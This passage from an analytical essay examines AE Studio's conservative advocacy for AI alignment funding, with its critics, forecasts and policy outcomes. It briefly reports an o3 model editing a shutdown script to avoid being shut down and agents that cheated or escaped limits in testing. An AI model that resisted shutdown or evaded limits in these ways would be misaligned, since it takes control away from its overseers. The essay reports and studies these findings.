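Sotala also doubted the talk's claim that the big AI companies want people to have their closest relationships with AI. He later accepted that this was partly true of Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but thought Miller could have made the point about marriage without the caricature.

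Another reader asked whether Miller shared his audience's fear of atheism, and thought it a bit manipulative to talk that way if he didn't. Miller said he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now agnostic. He objected to AI safety people dismissing religion, and to transhumanists who want machines to replace humanity. So a genuine conservative can still be accused of pretending if he talks as though he shares beliefs that he doesn't hold.

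### Republicans as cover

By 2026 opponents of AI regulation were making that charge against the whole field. Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, said in *The $43 Billion Machine* that EA donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. It put their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. According to the Washington Examiner, the group also alleged that the movement had hired six lobbyists and firms with Republican ties "to provide them cover", while its staff, donors and policies stayed overwhelmingly Democratic.

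The headline sum is a poor measure of spending on AI politics because it includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which also funds work unrelated to AI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of the figures "deceptive even for them". Bull Moose also has its own stake, since it wants federal law to override state AI rules. But a heavily Democratic donor base is plausible, given that AE Studio's survey found so few conservatives in the field.

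Organizations hire lobbyists for their contacts, so hiring Republicans doesn't prove deceit. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists six people lobbying on subjects that include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". They are Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman until 2023, three former aides to Republicans and two former aides to Democrats. It is fair to call such lobbyists a cover if they have no say in what their employers ask for, but the report doesn't show whether they do.

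The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made the most detailed accusation, which was against Humans First. It found that two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group, and argued that the group was using a populist style to present an old EA agenda. In May 2026 Humans First published a letter, signed by more than 60 Trump loyalists including Bannon, asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had separated from the Center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. She said stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in.

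The Dossier conceded that Bannon and Beck, who had both signed an earlier declaration on AI, might be sincere and had reached their views in a "distinctly conservative and biblical" way, but it said the organizers had "harvested" those views. The concession weakens the charge a good deal, because most coalitions form by finding people who already agree and asking them to sign. The complaint that Humans First was not open about its founders is stronger.

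AE Studio was less exposed to the accusation in 2024 because it was paying for its own research and had changed the policy as well as the presentation. It told Republicans that no slowdown was necessary, although most of the alignment researchers in its own survey wanted one. This position made the firm harder to dismiss as a front for the field, but it also drew the most detailed criticism from within the field.

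## What AE Studio asked the government to do, and what followed

AE Studio had told Republicans that the country didn't need to slow down, and mainly asked the government to pay for research instead. Berg and his colleagues wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that when lawmakers asked how anyone would actually align AGI, they gave as their "clearest tangible directive" a public and private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Rosenblatt repeated the request that winter in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a syndicated op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. In February 2025 he added more ideas on the City Journal podcast, and AE Studio made three proposals in its essay comparing alignment to military engineering.

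| Request | How it would work | Amount named |
|---|---|---|
| A Manhattan Project for alignment | Public and private money pays for many unconventional research ideas at once | None |
| DARPA funding | The agency puts money directly into alignment research | Eventually hundreds of millions or billions of dollars |
| Rewards for early adopters | Companies that use the best alignment methods, or publish evidence of testing new ones, get computing credits, grants or preference for contracts; other companies pay no penalty | None |
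| Automated research | Specialized AI agents do alignment research, in large numbers as soon as they are competent | None |
| Computing power on federal land | Data centers on federal land, or with federal funding, reserve a percentage of their computing power for alignment research | No percentage |

Only the federal-land rule would force a company to do anything. Rosenblatt said on the podcast that he disliked government involvement and would rather encourage private investment, but he defended the rule by saying that alignment research is good for the companies anyway. The best argument for requiring research that already benefits them is probably that it also helps their rivals, so each company spends less on it than would suit them all. In that case the rule does cost each company something, and AE Studio was asking for a small alignment tax.

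The essay also doesn't mention that the plan for automated research would need alignment researchers to sort through the agents' output, even though the shortage of those researchers is the reason for using agents. AE Studio thought the agents would be worth running even if only about 1% of their output was "remotely useful". At that rate, researchers would have to find 100 useful results among every 10,000.

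Rosenblatt also wanted better security at AI labs and strict export controls on chips, which he expected to keep China behind even if its engineers found more efficient methods. He opposed a Texas bill against "algorithmic discrimination" because he thought nobody could build an AI that complied with it. In June 2025, Texas passed a narrower version that bans discrimination only when it is intentional.

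### Who decides what counts as alignment

Jordan McGillis, who interviewed Rosenblatt for City Journal, asked how a firm could credibly show the officials in charge of funding that it was working on alignment. Rosenblatt called this "a great question" that probably deserved more thought, but he didn't propose a test. He worried that regulation might get in the way of the research.

All five requests need a definition of alignment research. If a data center on federal land had 100,000 chips and had to reserve 5% of them for alignment, its owner could assign 5,000 chips to RLHF, AE Studio's main example of an alignment technique, and comply without doing anything new. In the essay, AE Studio asks only for "capability-friendly" alignment research, which makes this easier.

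The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for one part of the plan, because its scientists tried several ways of producing bomb material at once without knowing which would work. But they could test their work by setting off a bomb in the desert. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will stay aligned once it is more capable than the people checking it. Officials could pay for narrower results that outsiders can verify, such as finding a hidden behavior that another team planted in a model. That would probably exclude some of the speculative work AE Studio most wants the government to fund.

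### Diversion and self-interest

A commenter who loved the post asked how to make an AI Manhattan Project advance safety more than capabilities. The commenter could imagine that members of Congress who sincerely believe in AI safety might fund such a project, but that it would speed up capabilities because the person they put in charge "turns out to be more of a hawk than they expected".

Rosenblatt's op-ed strengthens this worry. He asked for a Manhattan Project for alignment, but he ended by agreeing with a congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project to win the AI race, and he asked that it prioritize both "capabilities and AI alignment". Capabilities are much easier to measure, so a program with both aims would tend to drift towards them. The idea of a negative alignment tax would also make the drift hard to notice. If good alignment research makes AI more capable, a director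 who has produced only a more capable AI can call it a success. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project.

AE Studio was also asking for money for its own kind of work. It acknowledges in a footnote to the post that it at first felt "disinclined" to promote neglected approaches in Washington because they are what it works on. It changed its mind after people advised it to be more direct, and found that the idea "resonated surprisingly well with conservatives", especially when combined with negative alignment taxes and economic competitiveness. The most detailed critic in the thread called this kind of message "wishful thinking and poor expectation management" and wasn't surprised that conservatives liked it.

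AE Studio's self-interest doesn't make its request wrong, since a firm that believes in an approach will naturally both work on it and recommend it, and AE Studio had been paying for the work itself. The firm disclosed that interest to LessWrong readers, but not in the newspaper op-ed, which praised "early private-sector efforts" and identified Rosenblatt as AE Studio's CEO without mentioning that his firm does alignment research.

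### Using Xi's fears

Berg and his colleagues wanted the United States to lead aggressively on both AI capability and safety, and to deal with China from that position. They cited the "Pottinger Paradox", the idea that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation. They also thought Xi Jinping might already be worried about AI. He had said that it would determine "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable, and Henry Kissinger had visited Beijing to warn him about it. A footnote advised some skepticism about such statements.

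Rosenblatt was blunter on the podcast. He hoped that Trump would "leverage and bully Xi on his AI doomerism stuff" until China slowed down or followed America's lead, though he guessed that the subject might be only number 20 or 100 on Xi's list. This fits badly with the firm's own theory that alignment makes AI stronger, because a frightened Xi should then invest heavily in alignment, which would speed China up. Four months later, Rosenblatt (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal, in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, that Beijing already linked controllable AI to geopolitical power, and that this was a reason for America to hurry.

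On LessWrong, a commenter who supported the outreach agreed that appeals to the good of the whole world sound naive in Washington, but said that strong Republican leaders do sign agreements that clearly serve American interests and can be verified. The commenter's examples included Reagan's arms control and the Abraham Accords, which Trump's first administration brokered between Israel and several Arab states. Another reader thought both precedents irrelevant, because Reagan was dealing with a Soviet Union that was liberalizing and falling apart, and the Accords were a deal among American allies. The second reader seems right about the precedents, since China in 2024 was neither liberalizing nor falling apart. That makes an agreement with China harder to reach, but it doesn't show that America would be better off without one.

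A third commenter answered with a comic dialogue about Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to turn away loses, but both may die if neither turns. The driver in the dialogue insists that steering is "simply a matter of engineering" and that there will be time to turn. His critic replies that racing gives each driver a reason to turn a little later, until there is no margin for error.

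Rosenblatt's plan is a familiar way to win at Chicken, because a driver who knows the other is more frightened can keep going. The winner at Chicken is safe once the other car turns, but a country that builds an AGI it can't control could still face disaster after its rival slows down. That is why Berg and his colleagues wanted America to lead in safety too. Frightening China into slowing down therefore helps only if the United States spends the extra time on alignment.

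According to the dialogue, China didn't want to race at all, and American hawks were to blame. DeepSeek's R1 soon showed that at least one Chinese company was trying hard to catch up, although the Chinese government may not have shared that ambition.

Official talks gave little sign that Xi's fears shaped Chinese policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to the first meeting, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss the most extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie opposes any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

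Interest in talks between the United States and China on AI had grown by 2026. Three American researchers and policy specialists went to China in April to discuss loss of control, and reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue. AI was on the agenda when Trump went to meet Xi in May. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* praised him for bringing China into talks, but emphasized keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The two governments can agree on that without either slowing its AI development. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke hoped for enough visibility to keep both sides from "racing in the dark". She noted that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the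 past year.

### The newspaper articles

From mid-2025, Rosenblatt and Berg wrote for a much larger audience, and their requests became vaguer. Rosenblatt's Wall Street Journal article of June 1, 2025, opened with a test by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it down. The model edited the script in 79 of 100 trials and still disobeyed 7% of the time when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Rosenblatt wanted Washington and the private sector to "race to fund alignment research", but he didn't name an agency, program or amount.

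Some of the article's claims were too strong. It said the model "rewrote its own code", but by the article's own account the model had edited a script that the researchers supplied. The New American's *AI Is Already Rebelling* repeated the sentence to right-wing readers, calling it a "stunning announcement". Rosenblatt also wrote that China had set up an $8.2 billion fund for "centralized AI control research". This appears to be the national AI fund of January 2025, which invests in the AI industry generally.

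On June 27, in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, Berg and Rosenblatt (2025) described their own experiment, which replicated and extended other researchers' work. They retrained GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, which took twenty minutes and cost $10, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would like. Some answers described futures in which Jews or white people were eradicated, and one described a future with members of Congress as "AI puppets". They said they had presented the results to senators and White House staff. They called for new alignment methods but again did not propose a particular law or budget.

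AE Studio also lists a New York Post article whose headline calls Trump's war on "woke AI" just "Step 1" and says the next step is to fight the "monster" within. Step 1 was evidently the order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It uses government purchasing, as AE Studio had recommended, but rewards neutrality instead of alignment research.

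Berg was still the firm's research director when he and Rosenblatt wrote their next Wall Street Journal article, published by January 1, 2026. *If AI Becomes Conscious, We Need to Know* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2026) opposed an Ohio Republican's bill that would define all AI systems as "nonsentient entities", and called for scientific investigation instead. By June 2026, when he wrote about AI consciousness for a newsletter in *Nobody Ever Checked* (Berg, 2026), Berg had left to run Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that studies the subject. He wrote a later Wall Street Journal article on the Pope's encyclical in that role, according to Chicago's Morning Answer's *Pope Leo's Encyclical Gets Half the Picture Right*, so that article isn't part of AE Studio's advocacy.

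The firm returned to its main theme in July 2026. AE Studio's *Media & writing* lists a Wall Street Journal article from that month, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, with the summary that winning the race and making AI safe "are the same problem". In 2024 Berg and his colleagues had stated that idea only conditionally. By 2026 the firm also had a technique to promote, developed with Anthropic, that confines dangerous knowledge to modules a developer can switch off.

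### Rosenblatt's forecasts

Before the 2024 election, Rosenblatt wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that if Kamala Harris won, there was a decent chance that Republicans would turn against AI safety because they would group it with progressive causes. If Trump won, he saw a good chance that the administration would lead on AI and that Republicans would then "fall in line". He compared this to the Covid vaccine, which he thought fewer people would have opposed if Trump had won in 2020 and it had been "Trump's vaccine".

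Nobody can test the Harris forecast, and early events went against the Trump forecast. Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office, as Fortune (2025) reported, and his administration said they had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. At a Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance turned the subject from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity", which Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called "bracing". In its essay, AE Studio agreed with Sacks that halting AI would be like ordering the tides to stop, and said that, despite Vance's comments, Washington had become much more open to concerns about advanced AI over the previous month.

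The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more mixed. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) described the new policy as mainly letting AI firms "make their own rulebook". But the plan acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and it recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The program resembles Rosenblatt's DARPA request, though the plan gave it no budget. The plan also called for opening federal land to data centers, but did not reserve any of their computing power for alignment.

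AE Studio may have had some influence on the DARPA program. Rosenblatt had asked for DARPA money five months earlier, and the firm had contacts in the White House. But DARPA was funding research on explainable AI years before AE Studio turned to alignment, so the agency didn't need an outsider to suggest the idea. On the "woke AI" order, a City Journal writer said he had worked with Sacks and other officials to define the problem, while Berg and Rosenblatt claimed only to have presented their results.

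Before the election, Rosenblatt had feared that Republicans would adopt "the Ted Cruz narrative" and block everything. Senator Cruz championed a ban on state AI regulation in Trump's budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump later tried to override state AI laws by executive order. Berg and Rosenblatt complained that the order did not address the problem they saw in Ohio, which was politicians "legislating answers before doing the science".

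The forecast looks better from late 2026. Trump signed an executive order in June, and Jewish World Review's *AI breaks free* reports that federal officials are now working with companies on a way to analyze the security threats from new models. The America First Policy Institute sees overwhelming public support for more government action to secure the most advanced AI. It also republished The Wall Street Journal's *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, which proposes regulating AI on the model of the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security. Other conservatives are still suspicious. The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* objects to adopting Anthropic's "safety regime" and treating the company's interests as the country's.

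Trump eventually acted on dangerous models, and some conservatives backed him, but this took 17 months and had several possible causes. AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents tried to cheat or escape limits during testing, and in April the evaluator METR reported 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intent. Humans First had published its letter to Trump in May. Any of these could have mattered more than AE Studio's briefings. The order also deals with security threats, whereas AE Studio had asked the government to pay for alignment research.

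### What "awardable" means

AE Studio now offers its research to the government as a supplier. Its alignment page says its work has "Awardable" status on three procurement marketplaces, one run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, one by DARPA, and one by IARPA, the research agency for the intelligence services. The first listing is for the switchable modules.

On marketplaces of this kind, a company submits a short pitch, often a video, and government reviewers assess it. If they approve it, an agency can negotiate a contract without holding a new competition. The label means that reviewers saw merit in the pitch, and it saves a buyer time, but it doesn't provide funding or guarantee a purchase.

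AE Studio names no contract next to the three badges. Its DARPA-funded projects are better evidence that a defense agency values the research, although an agency can fund a good proposal without being interested in the firm's policy ideas. The projects also strengthen the objection about self-interest. In 2024 consulting profits funded the lab, but the firm now tells officials that alignment is "a national asset" while offering to sell it to them.
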